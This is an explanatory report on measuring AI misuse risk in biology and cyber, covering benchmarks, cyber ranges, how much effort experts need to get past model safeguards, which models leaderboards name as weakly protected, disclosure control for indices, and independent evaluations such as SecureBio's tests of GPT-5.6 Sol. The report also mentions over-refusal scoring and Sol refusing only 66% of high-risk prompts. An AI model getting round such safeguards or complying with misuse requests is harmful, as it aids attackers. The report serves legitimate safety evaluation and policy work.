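All the models that answered beat the median expert on every task, but their lead is smaller than the averages suggest. The lowest of the four model scores on the sensitive task, 0.39, beat only about seven of the 13 experts. The experts' mean was much lower, at 0.22, because some of them did very badly. Liu and colleagues accept that they may have handicapped the experts by making them write code for jobs that a biologist would normally do with dedicated software or by hand.

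Liu and colleagues also checked whether success on the screen carried over to the laboratory. An older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, a person fed the error messages back to the model, and the procedure worked in all three experiments. This result is encouraging for the benchmark's validity, but it is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%.

The benchmark has two weaknesses for tracking capabilities over time. Two models already have perfect scores on laboratory automation, so that task can't measure further progress. On the sensitive task, half the models refused so often that they have no usable score. The refusals are an encouraging sign about safeguards, but they mean scores are missing for the task officials would most like to see measured. Developers could provide those scores by letting a trusted tester run the task with the safeguards off.

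Agent tasks and practical problems can be made much harder than this. *LifeSciBench*, a preprint hosted by OpenAI, covers seven kinds of scientific work and uses rubrics written by experts. The best of five models passed 36.1% of the tasks, and there were 171 tasks that no model passed. The benchmark is good at distinguishing between models, but it is less closely tied to specific obstacles to misuse because its tasks were designed to measure professional competence in the life sciences.

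The information formula gives a rough comparison of how informative these tests still are. The publishers don't report comparable slopes, so the last column assumes a slope of 1 for every test.

| Test | Best reported score | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| *LifeSciBench* | 36% | 0.23 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 61% | 0.24 |
| DualChem | 67% | 0.22 |
| ABC-Bench, sensitive task | 78% | 0.17 |
| UK institute's troubleshooting questions (2025) | about 83% | 0.14 |
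| ABC-Bench, laboratory automation | 100% | 0 |

The row for the UK AI Security Institute comes from its report that experts scored 44% on biology troubleshooting and the best systems scored almost 90% higher than that. Every leading system the institute tested in 2025 beat the experts on this task. Newer systems probably score higher still on several of these scales.

Companies also run private tests, and Epoch AI's main complaint was that outsiders can't tell what these tests measure. In one trial, Anthropic set a threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and the published report didn't give the range of possible scores. Outsiders also rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's test, so they can't use most private results to compare systems.

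Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they made the possibility plausible enough to justify Anthropic's extra precautions. Low scores on these tests were reassuring, but nearly all the scores are now high, which is ambiguous. More tests of the same kind therefore won't add much. The best remaining candidates are hard troubleshooting problems and long agent tasks, combined with trials with human participants to check what the results mean.

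### Task lengths and simulated networks

Cyber evaluators have found a partial way round saturation. They measure the length of the tasks that a system can complete, where length means how long a human expert would need. The UK institute borrowed the method from METR. In a simple version, the chance that a system completes a task of length $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta \log_2(h/t)\big)$$

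Here $h$ is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic curve is the same as in the Epoch method, with the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the system completes 73% of half-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour ones. The same system's horizon at 80% success is only 23 minutes, so readers need to know which success rate a horizon refers to.

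A time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage score, and it has no built-in ceiling. On the institute's cyber tasks, the horizon grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. The institute gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster.

Growth has apparently sped up since. In May 2026 the institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizon at 80% success, which covers mainly software tasks. If that pace lasts, the horizon will grow about fiftyfold in two years, compared with eightfold if it doubled every eight months.

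Time horizons can still exceed the range that a test measures reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best system had reached about that level by then. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but they have to work out how long each would take an expert, which gets expensive when a task takes two weeks.

The institute also grades tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023 the best systems completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025 they completed half, and the institute had seen the first system that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. Tracking several levels at once is a good defence against saturation, because scores on expert-level tasks start to rise as scores on apprentice-level tasks approach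 their maximum.

Single tasks don't test whether a system can string many together. To test that, the institute uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a system has to work through in stages. For one nine-stage range, the institute published results for the first three stages, each attempted separately. Systems increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom completed the other two.

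The best result to report from a range is progress at each stage. Suppose a system would complete three stages 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. It would complete all three only 2.4% of the time, and the variance, $p(1-p)$, would be 0.023 for complete success, compared with 0.24, 0.16 and 0.16 for the separate stages. An index that reported only complete successes would stay near zero for a long time and then rise with little warning.

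These range results cover systems released up to October 2025, so they shouldn't reassure anyone about later systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which has a "Critical" rating.

Cyber tests like these resemble real misuse more closely than biology tests do. A biology benchmark is a proxy for laboratory work with living material. In a cyber range, the AI system does much the same work as an intruder would, on much the same kind of machine, and a computer can check whether it succeeded. Attempts are also quick to repeat, whereas a novice biologist may need weeks for each one. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

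The tests don't perfectly match real attacks. A simulated network may have no staff watching for intruders, so repeated failures have no consequences. The institute warns that controlled tests leave out real-world factors such as cost and delay. Defenders benefit from the same abilities, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself show that attackers are gaining an advantage.

The number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) a system needs to reach a given success rate is worth tracking alongside the success rate itself. After the institute's staff improved one system's supporting software, the system needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach the same 25% success rate. A chart of the tokens needed at a fixed success rate would show this improvement more fully than a chart of the best score alone.

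### Who can get hold of a capable system

A system's abilities matter more to an attacker who can use them without supervision. Three indicators track access rather than capability, and they are more useful than the little attention they get would suggest.

One indicator that is still informative is the lag of open-weight models, the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of the first downloadable model that matches it. The UK institute's 2025 report put this lag at four to eight months, based on outside data. In July 2026, the institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

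Defenders can estimate from the lag how long they have to prepare. If a closed model with strong safeguards gains a worrying cyber ability in January, a downloadable model without enforceable safeguards may have it between May and August. The institute calls this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer". Software makers can use it to fix the flaws that the closed model can find.

A steady lag can still hide a widening gap in ability. If horizons double every $T$ months and open-weight models are $L$ months behind, the leading closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of

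$$2^{L/T}$$

During a six-month lag, horizons grow by a factor of 1.7 if they double every eight months and 2.8 if they double every four. An index should therefore give the lag both in months and as a difference in ability.

The 2025 estimates also differ by benchmark, with a lag of about four months on a popular general index and up to eight on METR's longer tasks. The institute suggests that developers who are behind may tune their models more heavily for mainstream benchmarks, or that open-weight models may be weaker at long tasks. If the first explanation is right, the four-month figure is partly an artifact of that tuning. The calculation also underestimates the average lag because it leaves out closed models that have not yet been matched. For example, if two models were matched after four and five months and a third is still unmatched after nine, the calculation gives an average of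 4.5 months.

Another access indicator is the effort experts need to get round a system's safeguards. The UK institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that, for biological misuse, the later one took about forty times as much effort. Few indicators measure an obstacle to misuse so directly, and a company can't easily raise the number without improving its safeguards.

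But a comparison of two systems is weak evidence for a trend, and biology is one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute saw much less progress in other areas and for open-weight models. It also found almost no relationship between a system's capability and its resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), so a capability index is a poor predictor of how well a system is protected.

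Average effort is a poor indicator because attackers can choose which system to attack. If an expert would need 40 hours to break one system's safeguards and one hour to break those of an equally capable system, the average is 20.5 hours, but a sensible attacker will choose the second system. It is better to publish the lowest effort among highly capable systems, without naming the system. Even that figure measures only the effort needed to discover a method. Once somebody shares the method, the next person needs very little effort until the company fixes the weakness.

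The release of specialised biological datasets could give the earliest notice, because a new dataset can appear well before the biological AI tool trained on it. The UK institute reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful data out of training can stop a model learning harmful abilities while keeping the benign ones, although it is still unclear how precise and effective this is. If the approach works, then access to the data matters too.

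A simple count of datasets would be nearly useless, because one rich dataset may matter more than fifty minor ones. Experts would have to rate each dataset by what a model could learn from it, and the ratings would be open to dispute. The increase in the number of highly rated datasets could be public for each broad category, but their names would belong in a restricted tier, for the same reason as the names of the Red tools. This indicator changes early and distinguishes one year from another, but of the three indicators, it has the least certain link to actual harm.

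### Reports of actual misuse

AI companies and government agencies sometimes report real cases of misuse. Unlike benchmarks, these cases show that somebody wanted to cause harm and found AI worth using. But the reports come only after the attempt, and often after the investigation too, so proxies such as benchmarks are still worth the effort.

The number of reports depends on much more than the amount of misuse. A simple model is

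$$R = M \times d \times s$$

where $M$ is the number of misuse attempts, $d$ the share that somebody detects and $s$ the share of detected cases that they disclose. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts in a year, companies detect 10% and disclose half of what they detect. The public hears of 50. The next year attempts fall to 800, but better monitoring doubles detection to 20%. Now the public hears of 80. Reported misuse has risen by 60% while actual misuse has fallen by 20%.

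The most careful company can look the worst, because a company that searches hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will report more cases than one that doesn't search. The second company may boast about its lower total. Reports are also easy to game, since a company can lower its total by monitoring less.

Open-weight models make the count misleading in the other direction. A company can monitor conversations on its own computers, but not what people do with a model they have downloaded. If attackers moved from hosted models to downloaded ones, $d$ would fall towards zero, and the reports would show misuse declining just as it became harder to stop.

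Companies and agencies also see different parts of each case. A company sees what a user asked for but usually not what the user did next. The police see a damaged network or a seized laboratory but may not know whether AI played a part. An indicator of misuse should show whether the AI system made a difference, and neither the company nor the police can tell that without matching their records case by case.

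Counts would be more useful if publishers disclosed the extent of their monitoring, for example by reporting cases per million conversations reviewed and saying when their monitoring changed. Common definitions would also help. The state laws on incident reporting may eventually supply some, but they usually won't cover failed misuse attempts.

The count is more useful for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because small cyberattacks are common enough for a change in the count to be informative, while serious biological attacks are too rare. Officials would learn more from a single well-documented biological case than from the count, because the case would show which safeguards the person had encountered and whether they had worked.

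## What can a published indicator reveal to an attacker?

A number that is useful to an official may also be useful to an attacker. Before publishing it, an evaluator has to judge how much an attacker would learn that they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and how much defenders would lose if the number stayed private. Both depend on how detailed the number is.

### Five levels of detail

| Level of detail | What an attacker could learn | What defenders lose if it stays private |
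|---|---|---|
| Overall trend | Almost nothing beyond the news | Early warning, and public grounds for spending money |
| Score by domain | Which broad field AI helps with most | A way to decide which ministry should act first |
| Score by narrow skill | Which human skills AI might replace | A way to decide which defence to strengthen |
| Named model or tool, with its safeguards | Which product to use | Public pressure on the developer, and advice for buyers |
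| Task content | Some of the hazardous knowledge itself | The chance to check the test and reuse it |

An overall trend reveals little to attackers because they can already see that AI is improving, and some have already found it useful. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, Peter Bergen describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. The group had used AI to plan attacks, and members of Islamic State had trained its fighters in person to use AI.

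A score by domain reveals slightly more. It might lead someone to choose a cyberattack over a biological one, but few people could attempt either. Bergen also cites research that terrorists usually prefer accessible and reliable technology, and a domain average is a poor guide to whether a particular product is accessible or reliable. The UK AI Security Institute publishes mostly at these two levels.

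Scores for narrow skills carry a more serious risk. Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme kept looking for scientists, and one it approached refused to help, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Anyone a group tries to recruit may refuse or call the police. If a chart shows that AI now matches specialists at one skill, a group could learn that it no longer needs to recruit them. The Frontier Model Forum normally lets public reports mention a sub-field such as virology, but accepts that evaluators may want to withhold even that after a worrying result.

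A named product is the first detail that an attacker can act on without further research. An attacker can also learn directly from task content, especially if the answers are published with the questions. But keeping these details secret also hinders research. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that private tests limit scientific work on measuring and reducing misuse, which is why they made their own questions public.

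### Working out a hidden score

A publisher can reveal a detail without printing it. Suppose an index of 60 is the plain average of four sub-scores, and the publisher prints three of them, 50, 55 and 60. Anyone can work out the fourth:

$$4 \times 60 - (50 + 55 + 60) = 75$$

The publisher presumably hid that score because it was the most worrying, but an attacker can calculate it from the index and the other sub-scores. Rounding the published figures to whole numbers doesn't help much. The index could be anything from 59.5 to 60.5 and each published sub-score could be half a point higher or lower, so the hidden score lies between 71.5 and 78.5.

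Comparing two editions of an index can also reveal a single model's score. Suppose ten unnamed models average 50 on a test. A well-known company releases a new model, the publisher adds it, and the average rises to 53. The new model must have scored $11 \times 53 - 10 \times 50 = 83$, and readers can identify it from its release date even though the publisher never named it. A chart of the best score over time, without model names, has a milder version of this problem, since a sudden jump points to whichever leading model had just been released.

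More complicated formulas don't remove the danger. With the Epoch method, a reader who knows a system's capability and a private test's difficulty and slope can calculate the system's expected score on that test. The actual score may differ, because systems have particular strengths, but the estimate could be good enough for an attacker to choose which systems to try.

A table that is harmless alone may be revealing when combined with one that somebody else published earlier. Publishers therefore need to check all their releases together, including old editions, and compare them with other people's databases.

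### Rebuilding a withheld list

The Global Risk Index withheld the names of the biological tools it rated. At a three-day hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues tried to work around this because they wanted to know whether American and British rules covered the kinds of tools in the index, which is hard to determine without knowing what the tools are.

They looked only at the category in which the index had called for the most immediate action. They took 361 tools from Epoch AI's public data and looked up where the corresponding author of each tool's research paper worked. This let them assign 103 of the tools to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the United Kingdom.

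The result was a list of candidates without ratings, which Manlangit and colleagues call a proxy for the index's own list and "not identical to it". Some influential tools were missing from the public data, and others had labels that didn't match the team's search.

The list would not help an attacker much, even if all 13 of the index's Red tools were among the 361 tools on it. Picking a tool at random from the list would give a 3.6% chance of finding a Red one, compared with about 1.1% for all 1,131 tools in the original search and 100% for the actual list of Red tools. Most of what the index withheld therefore stayed hidden, because the ratings are much harder to reconstruct than the names of candidate tools.

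Skilled biologists could use the index's public rubric to rate the candidates themselves, so withholding the list mainly protects it from people who lack the skill to rebuild it.

Manlangit and colleagues published their code and an interactive dashboard of 18 laws and policies, but withheld the data files that link particular tools to risk. They reasoned that publishing a list of powerful tools beside a list of gaps in the rules could guide misuse. Their project also shows how secrecy can hinder defenders, because a team with a legitimate question had to study a rough substitute for the real list, and nobody without access to the index can tell how far the answer applies to that list.

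### What an omission reveals

Suppose an evaluator tests the same five well-known models every quarter and normally names all five. One quarter it names four and adds that another model gave worrying results. Readers can immediately identify the fifth model. Even if the evaluator hadn't mentioned the worrying results, many readers would still suspect the missing model.

How much an omission reveals depends on how often the evaluator omits harmless models. As in the earlier example of nameless reports, suppose 10% of models are dangerous. This time the evaluator always withholds their names, and it also withholds a share $r$ of the harmless ones. If readers can work out which model is missing, the chance that it is dangerous is

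$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,r}$$

If the evaluator withholds no harmless names ($r = 0$), every omission identifies a dangerous model. To keep readers' suspicion of an omitted model down to 20%, the evaluator would have to withhold about 44% of the harmless names ($r \approx 0.44$). If it withheld every name, suspicion would stay at 10% and an omission would reveal nothing.

A fixed publication rule, such as always or never naming the models, avoids this problem because the evaluator treats every result alike. An evaluator that always names them will eventually have to publish a dangerous finding, but one that never does can't put public pressure on a careless company.

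The forum prefers to leave room for judgement because safety research can reveal a weakness nobody expected. A rule written in advance will indeed sometimes be wrong, but an evaluator can follow a fixed rule in public and still use its judgement in private. If it tells the developer and the government about a surprising result straight away, the public report can keep its usual format.

The publication rule should also cover timing. If an evaluator waits for a fix before publishing a weakness, a long delay suggests that the developer is struggling to fix it. Evaluators can avoid revealing this by publishing every result after the same delay.

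### Borrowing from official statistics

Census offices have a similar problem. They want to publish detailed tables about a population without revealing anything about a particular household, and the methods they use are known as *statistical disclosure control*. Several of them would suit an AI index.

One way to reveal less is to publish broad bands instead of exact scores. In the earlier example, if the publisher gave the index only as "55 to 65", the hidden sub-score could be anywhere from 53.5 to 96.5. But readers can no longer see small changes within a band, and a tiny change that crosses the edge of a band looks important.

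Delaying publication can give a company time to repair a weakness, but it works badly for trends because AI capabilities improve too quickly. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, a figure published 12 months late will be too low by a factor of $2^{12/4} = 8$.

Reporting by category hides individual tools only if each category contains enough of them. The Global Risk Index rated 57 tools from 24 countries, and its method has eight categories. A table of categories by country would have 192 cells, of which at least 135 would be empty. Many of the remaining cells would contain a single tool, which a reader who knew the field could probably name. Publishing separate tables for category and country would be much safer than publishing a combined one.

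Statistical offices often suppress any count below some minimum. But hiding one small number is not enough if the total is public. Suppose an index has 20 high-risk tools in four categories:

| Category | True count | Hide only counts below 3 | Hide another count as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | Hidden |
| D | 1 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

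A reader can find by subtraction that category D has one high-risk tool in the third column, but can learn from the last column only that C and D have four in total. The blank cells still stand out, but under a fixed rule they show little more than that some counts were small.

Large groups can also reveal individual ratings. If readers know which six tools a category contains and the publisher reports that all six are high-risk, they know every tool's rating. A publisher should therefore check how much the ratings vary within each group as well as how big the group is. For an index this small, publishing fewer breakdowns may be easier than protecting many.

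### Writing safer test questions

None of these methods protects the questions themselves. Evaluators who want to publish the questions have to write ones that would do little harm if an attacker read them.

WMDP, a quiz on hazardous knowledge that is now largely saturated, is the best documented attempt to publish an indicator safely. Li and colleagues began with accounts of how AI might help an attacker. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it, instead of asking about it directly. They reasoned that a model that lacks this related knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

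Specialists then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Two more specialists checked every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay. Lawyers also advised on whether publication would comply with American export controls.

Repeated checks catch many sensitive questions if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer notices a sensitive question 80% of the time, one reviewer would miss 20 out of 100, while three independent reviewers would together miss about one ($100 \times 0.2^3 = 0.8$). In practice, three reviewers would miss more, since specialists with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

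The filtering removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private. They tested two small open-weight models on the public and private questions, and each model scored about the same on both sets. They then applied *unlearning*, a technique for removing knowledge from a trained model. One model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its score on the private set fell to a similar level.

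This is good evidence that the safer questions could stand in for the sensitive ones, at least for those models. But a score of about 65% on 122 questions has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus eight points, and a match for two small models might not hold for a much stronger one.

The safer questions also make the test less realistic. Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps that works. A low score is more informative, so the test was most useful while models were doing badly on it.

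*Guardrail baselines* are simple safeguards placed around a model, including filters that block answers that look harmful. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) points out that WMDP can't test such a filter because its questions are multiple-choice, and a one-letter answer contains nothing for the filter to check. A test that asked for full written answers would be more realistic, but its answer key would be much more dangerous to publish.

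An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by publishing the safer questions and keeping a small, sensitive set private, as Li and colleagues did. If a new model's scores on the two sets diverge, the public set is no longer a good substitute for the private one.

### Announcing a danger without the details

Researchers sometimes think they should warn people about a danger but keep the details private. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues faced this problem with chemical weapons in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). An arms control conference in Switzerland had invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how others might misuse software like its own. In a computer experiment, the company found that the software could propose thousands of highly toxic molecules, but it did not make any of them.

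The team announced the finding but did not publish the molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, had never considered that their work could be misused, and expected that colleagues elsewhere hadn't either. They asked for better ethical training and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. They also suggested that developers offer their models through an online interface and share code and data only on request.

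The argument for publishing the paper was that a few private letters would have missed most of the people who needed the warning, since they were scattered across companies and universities. One objection is that the paper created an idea hazard, because someone who had never considered misusing drug-discovery software could read that doing so had worked.

Critics thought the danger was overstated. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, given how many such weapons already exist. Audrey Kurth Cronin, whom Bergen quotes, argued that a list of molecules is a long way from a weapon, because nobody knows whether the molecules can be made or would be stable and effective. Drug companies likewise find few usable products among millions of candidates.

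If the critics are right, the paper gave attackers little they could use, though it may have made chemical weapons sound easier to make than they are. Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel, written four years later, discusses the experiment and reviews terrorists' attempts to make such weapons, but reports no case of anyone imitating the experiment. That is mildly reassuring, though such a review would miss an imitator who failed unnoticed.

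Withholding the molecules was clearly right, because the warning worked just as well without them. It is less clear that the public needed to know how many there were or how quickly the software produced them. Those figures made the result memorable, but a drug company could have acted on a simple statement that its software needed access controls.

### Do warnings attract attackers?

Much of the case for withholding names and skills rests on attention hazards. The best-known evidence is an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, which a journalist found on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about them.

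René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest a possible source in their article for the Combating Terrorism Center. In November 1997 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, vividly warned about anthrax on television, and a photograph of that appearance was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda's programme started in May 1999, a few weeks after al-Zawahiri's message.

The warnings may have done less than the message suggests. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, believed that al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons followed the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Pita and Gunaratna also report that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, so some interest seems to have existed before Cohen's broadcast. Al-Zawahiri was also trying to persuade a colleague, which gave him a reason to say that the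 enemy feared these weapons.

The accounts also have different implications for publishers. If the Tokyo attack inspired al-Qaeda, there was little anyone could have done, because no government can keep an attack on a crowded subway out of the news. If official warnings inspired the group, officials could have spoken more carefully.

Either way, the programme failed. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri was unhappy with the first lead scientist's results and dismissed him in 2000. The invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory.

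Bergen's history supports the same conclusion. American leaders talked constantly about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after September 2001, yet the weapons terrorists made stayed crude. Islamic State at one point controlled more people than live in New York City and still could not build an effective programme to make them. Publicity might even have led some attackers to waste time on such weapons. Bergen notes that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed about ten times as many people in 2016 as a leading biological weapons researcher had killed in 2001.

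But a record of failed weapons is weak evidence against attention hazards, because publicity affects how many people try and has much less effect on whether they succeed. The expected harm from a warning is roughly

$$\Delta N \times p \times L$$

where $\Delta N$ is the number of extra attempts that it inspires, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $L$ is the harm from a success. Suppose a warning inspires five extra attempts. If each has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.005. If AI raised that chance to 2%, the same five attempts would produce 0.1, which is 20 times as many. History suggests that $p$ has been very low, and it leaves $\Delta N$ unknown. Bergen himself thinks that AI and synthetic biology could now lower the barriers.

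There is little systematic evidence on $\Delta N$. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of how often public warnings lead to attempts. Researchers rely on a few cases like al-Zawahiri's message, which survived by luck. People who ignored a warning had no reason to record it, so the surviving documents probably make warnings look more influential than they are.

AI companies could collect better evidence by measuring the change in harmful requests after someone publishes a ranking, both for the models it names and for similar models it leaves out. If requests rose by 30% for the named models and by 10% for the others, the 20-point difference would be a rough estimate of the ranking's effect. This method would miss people who download a model and use it privately, but it would provide more evidence than anyone has now.

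### Naming weakly protected models

Evaluators have acted without that evidence, and their practices differ. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing attention to vulnerable models, but several organisations now publish rankings that name them.

The research non-profit FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models did far better than the others when tested under the same conditions. FAR.AI named all four models but withheld some of its attacks. It argues that companies usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a model only with its predecessor, so buyers and officials can't tell which products are well protected. It also says that every weakness it found is of a known type that other companies already defend against. If so, a named company has no excuse for not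 fixing the problem.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) ranks 27 models and names the highest- and lowest-ranked. The organisation thinks general safety tests miss much of what terrorists ask for, and wants developers to test for these requests before release. Scale Labs also ranks named models by how readily they produce harmful material, and scores them on how often they refuse harmless requests, so a company can't look good by refusing everything. Publishers can instead name only the best models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, on Concordia AI's platform, reports that only two model families consistently scored above 80 on one set of tests. Since the platform covers 15 developers, this reveals little about which models did worst.

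How much a ranking helps an attacker depends on how many options he has and how hard they are to test. If $k$ of $n$ products would serve his purpose and he tries them in random order, he will on average need

$$\frac{n+1}{k+1}$$

tries to find one. With two weak models among four, that is about 1.7 tries, so a ranking saves him less than one. With 13 Red tools among 1,131, it is about 81 tries, and each could take days of work and a good knowledge of biology. Publishing the names would save him far more in the second case.

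Even a few extra tries help defenders somewhat, though, because an attacker who has to experiment on several chatbots gives each company a chance to notice him and close his account.

The benefit of naming a product depends on whether doing so can get it fixed. A company that hosts its model can add a filter within days, and customers who read the ranking can press it to do so. Nobody can do the same for a downloadable model. Some of the lowest-ranked models in Tech Against Terrorism's list are open-weight models with their safeguards already removed. Naming those mostly helps people who want to find them. A figure for the whole group would have made the same point to governments.

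Both sides also have their own interests. A ranking can embarrass the forum's members, which are AI companies, and independent testers attract more attention when their results are alarming. Still, each side's reasons suit different products. There is a good case for publicly naming a handful of well-known chatbots that their owners can fix, especially if the evaluator first tells each company privately and gives them all the same fixed time to respond. The forum's caution makes more sense for specialised biological tools and downloadable models.

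## Can a score from a secret test be trusted?

Keeping test questions secret protects the public, but it stops readers from checking the test. They can't see whether the answer key is right, whether the questions are too easy, or whether the tester treated every company's model alike. A company with a bad score can blame the test, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is right.

Publishing the questions could let them into the training data of later models, a problem called *contamination*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite Xu and colleagues, who in 2024 found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models they examined. If a model has memorised a share $f$ of the answers and can work out a share $a$ of the rest, its expected score is

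$$f + (1-f)\,a$$

A model that could answer 40% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised a quarter of the answers, would score 55%. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that larger models gain more from contamination. Newer models are often larger, so an index built on leaked questions could overstate progress.

Even when a test's questions are secret, a developer can inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. According to Singh and colleagues (2025), one leading company tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the best one. If all 27 were equally good and luck gave their scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. Preventing this requires a rule about which attempts count.

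### Independent evaluators with published rules

One solution is for someone other than the developer to run the test, under rules that anyone can read. SecureBio has published such rules for its own work. They build on AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems.

SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to measure what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Its public reports state which versions it had, and whether its access was too limited to judge something important.

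SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses which in every public report and never accepts payment that depends on the results. That rule doesn't remove all the pressure to please companies, because a company that dislikes a report can hire another evaluator next time. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that companies pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make an evaluator's income depend less on any one company's goodwill, although the industry would still be paying.

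The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material, and it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. That statement is especially useful to readers because they can't see what was removed.

SecureBio controls the methods and the analysis, publishes its own report alongside the company's, and corrects its errors publicly. But it promises a report only for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", so when there is no report, outsiders can't tell whether there was no assessment or the results were too hazardous to publish.

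To detect contamination, SecureBio keeps a *holdout set*, tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly compares scores on these tasks with scores on the others. In the earlier example, the model would score 55% on the leaked set and 40% on the holdout set. With 300 ordinary questions and 100 held out, the margin of error on that gap is about 11 points, so SecureBio would probably notice the leak. If the model had memorised only 10% of the answers, the gap would be 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. SecureBio also puts *canary strings*, distinctive sequences of characters, in its test files and looks for tasks that have leaked.

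These rules are better than common practice. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the kind of access they had. Enforcement is weak because SecureBio helped write the standard and reports on its own compliance. Evaluators also depend on companies for access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

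Governments could provide a more independent standard. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance to outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute summarises an article in which Canada's AI Safety Institute calls for evaluators to explain a test's purpose and method clearly while withholding hazardous datasets.

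### The assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a reader can learn under these rules. Before OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, SecureBio tested it on four sets of difficult questions and three sets of agent tasks, and SecureBio's scientists examined it by hand.

Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four question sets, and higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of them. Its biggest gain was on World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It scored 68% there, about nine points above OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.5. In another test, Sol had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered 82% of their original performance on average. On the most sensitive agent task, a version of Sol without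 refusal training set a record, while the version intended for release refused.

When SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards after the limited release, Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best-protected models. OpenAI had written that its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 was more intensive than for any earlier release. Readers can use SecureBio's figure to compare Sol's safeguards with those of other companies' models, which they can't do with OpenAI's description of its effort.

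SecureBio's summary post omits the score for the fourth question set, the dates of access, the source of funding, and any description of what SecureBio withheld. It refers readers to a separate technical report for the methods and all the benchmark scores. But many people will read only the summary, and a sentence on funding and another on redactions would have made it easier to trust.

SecureBio's earlier public report on GPT-5.5 gave more detail. SecureBio had access to the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours talking to it. SecureBio admitted that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

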